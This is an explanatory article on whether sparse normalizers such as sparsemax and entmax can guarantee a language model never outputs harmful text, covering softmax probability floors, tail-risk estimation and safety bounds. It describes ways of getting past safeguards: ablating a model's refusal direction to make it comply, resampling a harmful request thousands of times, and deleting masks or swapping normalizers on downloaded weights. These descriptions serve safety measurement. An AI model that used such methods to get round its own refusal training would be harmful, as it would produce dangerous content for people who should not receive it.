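# Can sparse output distributions guarantee that a language model never produces harmful text?

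## How a language model picks words, and what "never" would have to mean

A language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every piece in a fixed list, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. Their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, which makes harmful answers rare. Harmful answers remain possible because the usual way of computing the probabilities gives every piece in the list some chance of being drawn at every step. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a model stating that 2 × 2 = 5, which is unlikely, but "there is no hard constraint to prevent it".

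Some ways of computing the probabilities contain hard constraints. In a sparse output distribution, many of the pieces have a probability of exactly zero, so they will not come up however often the program runs. Exact zeros are easy to get for single pieces of text and for patterns that somebody can define formally, such as a list of banned strings, but using them to guarantee that a model never produces harmful text is hard, because nobody has a formal definition of harm as people mean the word.

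### Tokens

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, "cuts raw text into the units that a model reads and writes" (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*). Most tokenizers build their list of tokens, the vocabulary, by merging. They start from single characters, find the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, add that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeat. In a toy example from Baptista and colleagues, abcababc becomes dcddc when d replaces ab, and then ede when e replaces dc. After many rounds, most common words are single tokens, while rare words still take several. The shorter tokens stay in the vocabulary, so a model that has a token for ab can still write a and then b.

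Real vocabularies are large. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. A few of these tokens mark the parts of a conversation or the end of the text rather than standing for words.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

For each token in the vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, describe where it comes from. The network turns the whole text so far into a vector, and it holds another vector for every token. The logit is the inner product of the two, which measures how well the token fits the context. Logits can be negative and add up to nothing in particular, so a further function, the normalizer, has to turn them into probabilities that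 sum to one. The usual choice is softmax:

$$p(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u\in V}\exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, $V$ is the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that the model's operator chooses. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits, and a high one spreads it out. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with logits 3, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, softmax gives them probabilities of about 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 percent. The probability of c falls to 0.2 percent at temperature 0.5, and to about one in ten trillion at 0.1.

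Softmax gives every token with a finite logit a positive probability, because the exponential of any finite number is positive. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) points out that softmax can therefore never fully rule out an unlikely word. Cotterell and colleagues state the one exception, which is that a probability is zero if the logit is minus infinity. A programmer can set a logit to minus infinity by hand, which is how a hard mask works, but the network itself does not produce one. In most architectures the context vector has a bounded length, which also keeps the logits in a finite range. If they all lie between $-B$ and $B$, then every token has a probability of at least $\exp(-2B/T)/|V|$, whatever the prompt. With $B=20$, temperature 1 and the vocabulary of gpt-oss, this floor is about $2\times10^{-23}$. Softmax therefore guarantees that no token is ever excluded, whatever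 the prompt, which is the opposite of the guarantee wanted here.

Softmax also solves an optimization problem. Among all probability distributions $q$ over the vocabulary, it picks the one that maximizes the average logit plus $T$ times the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. Ji and colleagues look at what happens when some token has almost no probability. The entropy contains the term $-q\log q$, whose slope grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero. Moving a small enough amount of probability onto a token that has none therefore always increases the total, however low the token's logit, so the optimum gives every token some probability. If a different measure of spread has a finite slope at zero, some tokens can get a probability of exactly zero.

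As the temperature $T$ grows, all tokens approach the same probability. As $T$ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. It gives every other token a probability of exactly zero, so each prompt has only one possible answer, but it doesn't ensure that this answer is harmless.

### Support and exact zeros

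The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. Under softmax, the support at every step is the whole vocabulary. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls such a distribution "dense". A token's probability is an exact zero when the normalizer, or a rule applied after it, puts the token outside the support.

This is different from a probability too small for a computer to handle accurately. The documentation for JAX, a numerical computing library, says that its function for drawing tokens from logits is biased, in 32-bit arithmetic and the default setting, for events with a probability below about one in ten million. Another setting lowers that limit to about $10^{-14}$ but roughly doubles the computation. A token with probability $10^{-20}$ may therefore come up at the wrong rate, or perhaps not at all. But this is a rounding effect that a change of library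 or of a single setting can reverse, so it is not a sound basis for a guarantee.

### The tree of possible answers

An answer takes many steps. At each one the program computes the distribution over the next token, draws a token, and appends it to the text, which then becomes the input for the next step. It stops when it draws the end-of-text token or reaches a maximum length. The probability of a whole answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product, with one factor per token and a last one for stopping:

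$$P(y_1\dots y_n\mid x)=p(\text{end}\mid x,y_1\dots y_n)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t\mid x,y_1\dots y_{t-1})$$

The formula omits the last factor when the length limit cuts off an answer. It describes the great majority of models in use, but not some newer ones that generate a whole passage at once by gradually removing noise from it.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents this process as a tree. The root is the empty answer. Every node has one branch for each token in the vocabulary, labelled with that token's probability, and each path from the root to a leaf spells out one complete answer. Multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the probability of that answer. The tree is too big to search in full. With a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and the 128-token answer limit used in the paper's experiments, the number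 of leaves has 679 digits.

A text's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path through the tree, so the text is impossible if and only if at least one of them is exactly zero. A single zero therefore removes its branch and every continuation of that branch. Small probabilities don't rule a text out. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one percent, has a probability of $10^{-200}$ and is still in the support. Plain softmax never assigns a probability of zero, so every text that fits within the length limit is a possible answer to every prompt. How much probability the harmful texts receive, and how quickly repeated sampling would produce one, are separate questions.

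Probability zero means impossible here only because answers have a maximum length, which makes the tree of possible answers finite. Cotterell and colleagues give the example of a fair coin tossed forever, where each particular infinite sequence of heads and tails has probability zero, yet one of them occurs.

### The harmful set

A proof also needs a definition of "harmful text". The harmful set is the set of texts that the model must never produce. Nazeri and colleagues require this set to have one property: if a text is in the set, so is every continuation of that text. This means that adding more text can't make a harmful answer harmless.

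The idea comes from the theory of computer programs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) calls a requirement a safety property if it forbids some "bad thing" that cannot be remedied once it has happened, such as two processes writing to the same file at the same moment. Formally, every run of the program that violates the requirement has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy it, so the violation always occurs at an identifiable point. The paper contrasts this with liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens and which can still be satisfied after any finite beginning of a run.

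A test case from Nazeri and colleagues shows why the property suits text. They asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, about the best ways to rob a bank. Some of the possible answers they found open with a warning that bank robbery is a serious crime, then describe common methods anyway. The opening is harmless, but the answer enters the harmful set somewhere in the description, and a second warning at the end would not remove it. The harmful set therefore consists of entire subtrees of the tree, and cutting each one off at or before its first harmful node is enough.

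This property causes a problem for texts that state a dangerous falsehood and then refute it. If the statement alone counts as harmful, the model can't write such a text, at least not in that order. If it doesn't count, the definition has to allow an answer that stops before the refutation. The property also fits badly with some of what people want from a model, such as "always mention the side effects", which requires something good to happen.

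A judge must also decide which texts belong to the harmful set. The judge may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Nazeri and colleagues allow all three and require only that the judge label every text as harmful or harmless. A guarantee about the harmful set therefore covers only the texts that a particular judge labels harmful, and judges make mistakes.

### Four things "never" can mean

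People who say that a model will never produce harmful text may have any of four claims in mind. In order of increasing strength, with $\theta$ for the model's weights and $H$ for the harmful set, they are:

1. The token claim. After this prompt $x$ and this partial answer $y$, the token $v$ cannot come next: $p_\theta(v\mid x,y)=0$.
2. The prompt claim. No harmful text can follow this prompt: $P_\theta(H\mid x)=0$.
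3. The all-prompts claim. No harmful text can follow any prompt: $P_\theta(H\mid x)=0$ for every $x$.
4. The changed-weights claim. No harmful text can follow any prompt, even after somebody has changed the weights: $P_{\theta'}(H\mid x)=0$ for every $x$ and every $\theta'$ within that person's reach.

These four are the test for every mechanism described below, beginning with ordinary softmax.

These claims differ widely. The token claim concerns one branch of one tree. The prompt claim requires a cut somewhere on every path to a harmful leaf, and there are usually a great many such paths because people can phrase the same dangerous content differently. Nazeri and colleagues work at the prompt level, with a single fixed prompt. They remark that for models trained to avoid harm, the probability of harmful output may be extremely small but is "rarely exactly zero".

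The all-prompts claim must hold against an adversary who chooses the prompt. The model computes its logits afresh from each prompt, so each prompt has its own tree, and a branch that is missing from one may be present in another. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves that, within its mathematical framework, some prompt can trigger any behaviour that a model exhibits with a probability above zero, and longer prompts can make the behaviour more probable. Training that weakens a behaviour without removing it is therefore not safe against an adversary. The theorem does not cover behaviour with probability zero, which is probably the best reason to be interested in exact zeros. However, a zero that holds after only some prompts is of little use, because an adversary can try others.

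For the changed-weights claim, the opponent can also train the model further, or fine-tune it. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this with gpt-oss. Fine-tuning changes the logits, so it can also change which tokens have zero probability if those zeros depend on the logits. The claim also has to specify what else the opponent may change. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can replace a sparse normalizer with softmax, or delete a mask, and put every token back in the support without any training.

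## The probability that softmax leaves on harmful text

The residual mass is the total probability that softmax leaves on harmful texts. It can't be zero, but it could in principle be so small that nobody would ever see a harmful answer. Whether it is that small depends less on softmax than on the makeup of the harmful texts.

### The floor under a single token

The finite range of the logits puts a floor under every token's probability. Divide the logits by the temperature, and let $R$ be the gap between the highest and the lowest at one step. The floor comes from giving the numerator of softmax its smallest possible value and every term of the denominator its largest:

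$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u\in V}e^{z_u}}\;\ge\;\frac{e^{z_{\min}}}{|V|\,e^{z_{\max}}}=\frac{e^{-R}}{|V|}$$

With a range of $R=30$ and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the floor is about $7\times10^{-19}$. A text of 200 tokens, each at the floor, has a probability of about $10^{-3627}$. The true minimum is usually higher, because a token reaches the floor only if nearly all the others share the top logit. If a single token dominates instead, the lowest one gets about $e^{-30}$, or $9\times10^{-14}$, and a text of 200 such tokens has a probability of about $10^{-2606}$.

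Standard training doesn't push these probabilities to zero. The downward push on an unwanted token's logit is proportional to the token's remaining probability, so it weakens as the probability falls. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, suggest this is one reason trained models keep their logits within a moderate range. They measured ranges between 0.09 and 32.74 in two small Google models, Gemma 2B and 7B. These logits were inside the attention layers, which weigh parts of the input against each other, and the output logits may behave differently. The value of 30 used here is only an illustration.

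### Every text appears eventually

If a text has probability $p > 0$ of being the answer to a prompt, the chance that $n$ independent answers all differ from it is $(1-p)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. Somebody who repeats the prompt forever will therefore see every possible answer, including harmful ones, with probability one.

The argument needs more care when the prompt changes from one query to the next, or when the program keeps adding to a single text. The probabilities must then have a common floor, and being positive each time is not enough. Suppose a text has a chance of 1/4 of appearing on the first try, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. The chance that it never appears is

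$$\left(1-\tfrac14\right)\left(1-\tfrac19\right)\left(1-\tfrac1{16}\right)\cdots=\tfrac12$$

A language model might behave like this when it gets stuck in a loop. In an Alignment Forum post, Jan K had OpenAI's ada model write coin flips as zeros and ones. After four or five identical flips in a row, the model continued the run with high probability. If the chance of breaking the run kept falling fast enough, the run might never end.

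In transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, every token's probability stays above a fixed positive value, because the logits stay within a fixed range whatever the text. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) proves this for the end-of-text token, however long the text becomes. A transformer will therefore stop with probability one, a result the paper connects to the Borel–Cantelli lemmas, the standard theorems on whether events recur forever. Because each text ends, the "eventually" argument concerns many separate answers more than one endless text.

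If the probability of a harmful text is $10^{-3627}$ per answer, it makes no practical difference that the model would eventually produce one. A trillion queries a day for a trillion years would produce fewer than $10^{27}$ answers. If harmful texts consisted only of tokens near the floor, softmax would be safe enough for any purpose.

### Harmful texts made of ordinary tokens

Most tokens in a harmful answer have probabilities well above the floor. A model trained to refuse usually opens with a refusal, but it also gives some probability to openings such as "I can provide general information", after which each word of a harmful answer may be quite likely. If such openings have a total probability of one in 10,000 and harmful text follows them half the time, the residual mass is one in 20,000. Each 200-token answer is still extremely improbable, but there are so many ways to word it that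 their probabilities add up.

Nazeri and colleagues found harmful answers in all seven of their experiments, even though they let the model draw only from the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step, which removes the low-probability tail entirely. In one case, the token IAA had a low probability but was repeatedly among the ten most likely. Answers that began with it went on to name ingredients on the judge's list of banned terms.

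Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often this happens when someone repeats the same request. They used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without adding any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's training). They gave each request to five small open-weight models, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. A classifier scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

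| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, greedy decoding gave harmful answers to 1 of 313 requests, and repeated sampling gave harmful answers to 56. The models' ranking also depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after 1,000 samples per request.

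Mistakes by the judge can greatly inflate such a count. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would mark about 63 percent of requests as having a harmful answer, even if none did. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes. But it flagged only 17.9 percent of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so if false alarms were spread evenly over that model's answers, they can't have been more common than about one in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms would explain only a small part of the figure for Llama-3.1-8B, unless that model's harmless answers are much easier to mistake for harmful ones.

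### Estimating harm too rare to sample

Plain sampling can't measure a probability far below one divided by the number of samples. As Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out, the count in that range is almost always zero, so it can't tell a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Importance sampling gets around this by drawing answers from a second model, the proposal, which produces harmful answers more often, and then correcting for the difference. With $p$ for the model under test, $q$ for the proposal, and $h(y)=1$ if the judge calls answer $y$ harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ answers is:

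$$\hat P(H\mid x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i),\qquad y_i\sim q$$

Suppose that a tenth of the proposal's samples are harmful answers, and that each is 10,000 times less probable under the model. A hundred draws then contain about ten harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimated probability of a harmful answer is about one in 100,000. Plain sampling from the model would need about 100,000 draws to produce one harmful answer. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the model can.

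Angell and colleagues built their proposals by weakening the model's tendency to refuse. They averaged the model's activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Removing part of that direction while the model writes makes it more compliant. Removing too much produces answers that the original model would hardly ever write, which makes the importance weights vary widely. They therefore blended the weakened model with the original, switched to the original alone after the first few tokens, and used a tenth of the requests to find the best settings.

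The estimates mostly agreed with brute force (the share of harmful answers among 10,000 plain samples) while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would usually contain no harmful answer. The comparison left out requests for which brute force had found no harmful answer, so it tests the method only down to about one in 10,000. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of $5\times10^{-12}$ for Phi-4, and brute force could not confirm them. Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of the request, and Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording can change it by several orders of magnitude.

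Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They train the proposal by changing the model's weights and need no initial examples of the rare event. They tested the method on events whose probability they could establish independently, down to $10^{-9}$. For one family of events between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model, 95 percent of the estimates for events below $10^{-7}$ were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability.

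This kind of estimate can still be badly wrong without any warning. Suppose that half of a model's residual mass lies on answers in one style and half on answers in another, and that the proposal almost never produces the second style. Nearly every batch of samples will then give half the true value. Very rarely, an answer in the second style will turn up with an enormous weight, and these rare cases make the method correct on average. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage, and they note that the weights seen so far can't be used to certify anything about harmful answers that haven't come up yet.

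Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, instead use extrapolation to estimate how often a model complies with a harmful request. They blend the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a copy whose refusal direction has been removed, measure how often the blends comply, and extend the trend to the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly linearly as the blend approaches the original. The method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling to identify requests that the model would sometimes comply with, and it did better than importance sampling. But the linear trend is an empirical observation that may not hold elsewhere, so the method can't guarantee an upper bound on the compliance rate.

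### What sampling can prove

Plain sampling needs more answers than these methods, but it supports a rigorous statement. Suppose that $n$ independent answers to a prompt are all harmless. If the true probability of harm were $p$, a clean run like this would have a chance of $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives an upper bound, with 95 percent confidence, of

$$\bar p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

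This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a method from 1934 that also covers runs with some harmful answers. The interval's lower end is the probability of a harmful answer at which a count at least as high as the observed one would be barely plausible. Its upper end is the probability at which a count at least as low would be barely plausible. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a 95 percent interval from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version, which splits the 5 percent between the two ends and so gives an upper end of about $3.7/n$ after a run with no harmful answers.

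The upper bound shrinks slowly and never reaches zero. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a probability is below one in a billion takes about three billion clean answers, all to the same prompt and with the same settings. Nazeri and colleagues allowed each method only 1,000 tokens in total, enough for roughly a dozen to a hundred answers. Their upper bounds after clean runs were between 4 and 28 percent.

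Sampling helps even less with the lower bound, which stays at zero until a harmful answer turns up. Nazeri and colleagues raise it by searching the tree of possible answers. The exact probability of any text can be computed from the model, so the search can count a harmful answer without having to sample it. The search repeatedly extends the most promising partial answer, ranked by its probability and by how far the network's activations point in a "harmful" direction. When the judge labels a partial answer as harmful, the program adds that answer's probability to a running total and leaves the branch. Every continuation of a harmful text is also harmful, so the whole branch counts, and no branch counts twice. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search misses harmful answers. Unlike a confidence interval, this bound can be wrong only if the judge makes mistakes.

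This method gives bounds from zero to about $10^{-6}$. The highest, $1.3\times10^{-6}$, was for the question about ways to rob a bank, with Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 0.4. When the same model was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, the bound rose from $4\times10^{-19}$ at temperature 0.2 to $4\times10^{-7}$ at temperature 1. The same request to Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.2 gave a bound of $8\times10^{-40}$. These figures apply to models restricted to their 10 or 20 most likely tokens, and the same answers would be slightly less probable under plain softmax.

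A small lower bound is not evidence that harm is rare. Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for software to break into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, sampling at temperature 1 from the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and 10 percent of the answers were harmful (interval 2.7 to 23.5 percent). For the same case, the search produced a lower bound of only $6\times10^{-16}$, because it added up the probabilities of just the few harmful answers it had found. Nearly all of the probability of harmful text lay on wordings that the search never reached.

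### From one answer to millions of queries

Whether a given residual mass is tolerable depends on how many people use the model. Angell and colleagues take the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output. That makes an average of one harmful output a day. They give the chance of at least one as approximately 1 as well, but this shortcut works only when the average is much smaller than one. The correct figure is

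$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx1-e^{-1}\approx63\%$$

Over a week the chance rises to 99.9 percent. The average is still one harmful response a day if the risk is uneven across queries, for example if one query in a thousand is a harmful request and the model complies with one in a thousand of those.

| Probability of harm per query | Chance of at least one harmful output in a million queries | In a billion | In a trillion |
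|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| Exactly zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

People send language models billions of queries a day, so large services are already well past the table's first column. A single attacker can also reach later columns by sending the same request thousands of times, as Angell and colleagues did.

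Testing can't keep up with this growth. To hold the chance of any harmful output in $N$ queries to 1 percent, the probability per query must be at most about $0.01/N$. Since $n$ clean answers from plain sampling give an upper bound of $3/n$, showing this takes $300N$ clean answers. A developer would have to run 300 times as many test queries as the service will receive, drawn from the same mix of prompts, and have a judge check every answer without missing any harm. The right mix is also hard to get. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) states that most safety tests before release are unrepresentative and give limited evidence about how often bad behaviour will occur in use. Its alternative estimates these rates under conditions like those of real use, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra,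 Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method also loses resolution once events become rare enough.

An exact zero on the whole harmful set would avoid this problem, because the risk would not grow with the number of queries. A probability of $10^{-30}$ would work just as well in practice, since no service will ever answer $10^{30}$ queries, but no feasible amount of sampling could establish it. An exact zero is provable without sampling if it follows from how the program computes its probabilities.

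## Sparsemax and entmax: normalizers that output exact zeros

Sparse normalizers convert the same logits as softmax into probabilities that sum to one, but they assign exactly zero to any token whose logit is low enough. Whether these zeros help prevent harmful text depends on which tokens the model learns to give low logits.

### Why a quadratic penalty allows zeros

Softmax maximizes the average logit plus $T$ times the entropy. Ji and colleagues treat this as one case of a more general problem:

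$$p=\arg\max_{q}\Big[\sum_{v\in V}q(v)\,z_v-T\,\Omega(q)\Big]$$

Here $q$ ranges over all probability distributions on the vocabulary, and $\Omega$ penalizes concentrating probability on few tokens. If $\Omega$ is the negative entropy, $\sum_v q(v)\log q(v)$, the solution is softmax. If $\Omega$ is the quadratic penalty $\tfrac12\sum_v q(v)^2$, the solution is sparsemax, which *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced as an alternative to softmax.

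We can see why only sparsemax can reach zero by looking at what happens when a tiny amount of probability moves onto a token $v$. The net gain in the total, per unit of probability, is the logit $z_v$ minus $T$ times the slope of the penalty. At the optimum, every token in the support has the same net gain, $\eta$. Otherwise, moving probability from a token with a lower net gain to one with a higher net gain would improve the total. A token can stay outside the support only if its net gain at zero probability is at most $\eta$.

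With the entropy penalty, as described earlier, the net gain at zero is infinite, so no token can stay there. With the quadratic penalty, the slope is simply $q(v)$, which is zero at zero. The net gain of an excluded token is then just its logit, and the token stays out whenever that logit is at or below $\eta$. For the tokens in the support, $z_v-T\,q(v)=\eta$, which gives the whole solution:

$$p(v)=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{z_v-\eta}{T}\right)$$

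### Finding the threshold

At temperature 1, $\eta$ is the threshold τ. Sparsemax subtracts τ from every logit and replaces negative results with zero. The only work lies in finding the value of τ that makes the results sum to one, and Martins and Astudillo give a short algorithm for it:

1. Sort the logits from highest to lowest, $z_{(1)}\ge z_{(2)}\ge\dots$
2. Find the largest $k$ for which $1+k\,z_{(k)}>z_{(1)}+\dots+z_{(k)}$. This is the number of tokens in the support.
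3. Set $\tau=\big(z_{(1)}+\dots+z_{(k)}-1\big)/k$.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with logits 2.0, 1.6, 0.9 and −1.0. For $k=2$, the left side of the test is 1 + 2 × 1.6 = 4.2 and the right side is 3.6, so the second token passes. For $k=3$, the left side is 3.7 and the right side is 4.5, so the third token fails. The fourth also fails. The threshold is (3.6 − 1)/2 = 1.3, and the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0.

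Softmax gives the same four tokens probabilities of 0.487, 0.327, 0.162 and 0.024. Sparsemax gives the third token a probability of zero, so it does more than remove tokens with tiny probabilities.

### Entmax, between softmax and sparsemax

*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* introduced a family of normalizers that contains both. It replaces the entropy with a measure of spread that depends on a number α, and the solution for α above 1 is

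$$p(v)=\max\big(0,\ (\alpha-1)\,z_v-\tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where τ again makes the probabilities sum to one. Setting α to 2 gives sparsemax, and letting it shrink towards 1 gives softmax. As α grows without limit, all the probability moves to the token with the highest logit. Every α above 1 allows exact zeros. Because the formula multiplies the logits by α − 1 before comparing them with τ, the cut-off in terms of the original logits is τ/(α − 1).

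For α = 1.5, the formula halves the logits, subtracts τ and squares what remains. In the example, the halved logits are 1.0, 0.8, 0.45 and −0.5, and τ has to satisfy

$$(1.0-\tau)^2+(0.8-\tau)^2+(0.45-\tau)^2=1$$

The solution is about 0.22, which corresponds to a logit of 0.44. The third token, with a logit of 0.9, now has a probability of about 0.05, and the fourth still has a probability of exactly zero.

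| Token | Logit | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax | Sparsemax at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.487 | 0.61 | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| Second | 1.6 | 0.327 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.162 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Fourth | −1.0 | 0.024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equation for τ is linear for sparsemax and quadratic for 1.5-entmax, so a program can solve both exactly. For most other values of α, it has to approximate τ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The output still has exact zeros, but if the search stops early, a token whose logit is very close to the cut-off can be wrongly zeroed or wrongly kept. Neither method adds much time. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* reports that one translation system trained at 14,500 words a second with softmax, 13,000 with 1.5-entmax, and 10,500 with the halving method.

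Sparsemax at temperature 1 gives zero probability to every token whose logit is at least 1 below the highest, because no probability can exceed one and so the threshold can't be more than 1 below the highest logit. For entmax in general, a gap of $T/(\alpha-1)$ is enough, which at temperature 1 is 2 for α = 1.5 and 5 for α = 1.2. Tokens with smaller gaps may or may not get zero, depending on the other logits. In the example, the sparsemax threshold is 1.3, only 0.7 below the highest logit.

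The temperature also matters, because the program divides the logits by it before applying the normalizer. At temperature 2, the gaps between the logits halve, and sparsemax again gives the third token a nonzero probability, about 0.03. In this example, the support contains only the first token at temperatures up to 0.4, the first two up to 1.8, the first three up to 7.5, and all four above that. Any guarantee that relies on sparsemax must therefore fix the temperature as well as the weights.

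### A training loss that tolerates zeros

Language models learn by predicting the next token of existing text. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token that came next. This loss doesn't work with exact zeros, because it is infinite whenever that token has zero probability. Martins and Astudillo considered adding a small constant to every probability, but the resulting loss is not convex (it can have several low points), which makes training less predictable.

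They instead worked backwards from the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the logits. For softmax, the gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities, minus 1 at the reference token. They looked for a loss with the same gradient but with sparsemax probabilities in it, which means that an excluded token gets no push unless it is the reference. For a reference token $r$ and support $S$, the result is

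$$L(z;r)=-z_r+\tfrac12\sum_{j\in S}\big(z_j^2-\tau^2\big)+\tfrac12$$

In the running example, this loss is 0.09 if the reference is the first token, 0.49 for the second, 1.19 for the third and 3.09 for the fourth. The last two losses are finite and their gradients raise the reference token's logit, so the model can learn from a token to which it had assigned zero probability.

The standard loss is never exactly zero, because softmax never gives the reference token a probability of one. The sparsemax loss reaches zero when the reference token's logit is at least 1 above every other logit. Sparsemax then gives that token all the probability, and the training example stops changing the model. The required lead is called the margin, and for α-entmax it is $1/(\alpha-1)$.

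*Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019), which studies a broad class of such losses, proves that exact zeros and finite margins go together for measures of spread that add up one term $h(p)$ per token. The reason is easy to see by starting from a distribution that puts everything on the reference token and moving a sliver of probability to a competitor. This costs the difference between their two logits and gains some spread, at a rate of $h'(0)-h'(1)$. If the lead is at least as large as that rate, moving the sliver doesn't pay. For entmax, $h(p)=(p-p^\alpha)/(\alpha(\alpha-1))$, and the rate is

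$$h'(0)-h'(1)=\frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)}+\frac{1}{\alpha}=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}$$

For the ordinary entropy, $h'(0)$ is infinite, so no finite lead is ever enough.

Zeros also break the usual way of scoring a finished model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of $n$ tokens that it has not seen:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t\mid y_1\dots y_{t-1})\Big)$$

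A model that gives every token in a human-written reference text a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20 on that text. If it wrongly gives even one of those tokens a probability of zero, the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity and the perplexity of the entire text is infinite, however good the other predictions are.

*Sparse Text Generation* proposes three replacements for perplexity. The first, ε-perplexity, adds a small constant ε to every probability and rescales. This keeps the result finite but puts every token back in the support, so the model being scored differs slightly from the one that writes the text. The sparsemax score avoids this problem. It is the probability of the reference token plus $\tfrac12\sum_v p(v)(1-p(v))$, a measure of spread, and always lies between 0 and 1. In the running example, it is 0.91 if the first token is the reference and 0.21 if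 the third is. The third replacement, Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the distance between the prediction and the reference token and is also bounded.

### How small the support becomes

*Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* tested sparse outputs in 2019 on two tasks, using recurrent networks, an older architecture than the transformer. In German-to-English translation, 1.5-entmax left an average of 16.13 possible words per step out of 17,993, and sparsemax left 7.55. 1.5-entmax also scored higher than softmax on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, in all six combinations of language pair and direction. From Romanian to English, for example, it scored 30.15 against 29.12. These models also used 1.5-entmax in their attention layers, so the output layer may account for only part of the improvement.

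The other task was to inflect words, for example to turn "draw" into its past participle. With about 10,000 training examples per language, the best model gave all its probability to a single answer for 81 percent of the test words. For 87 percent, the search program could list every answer with nonzero probability. A program that can list every possible answer to a prompt can also pass each one to a judge, and so prove that no harmful text can follow that prompt. But such lists are short only when the task leaves little choice. With 16 possible words at each of 20 steps, there are about $10^{24}$ possible sentences.

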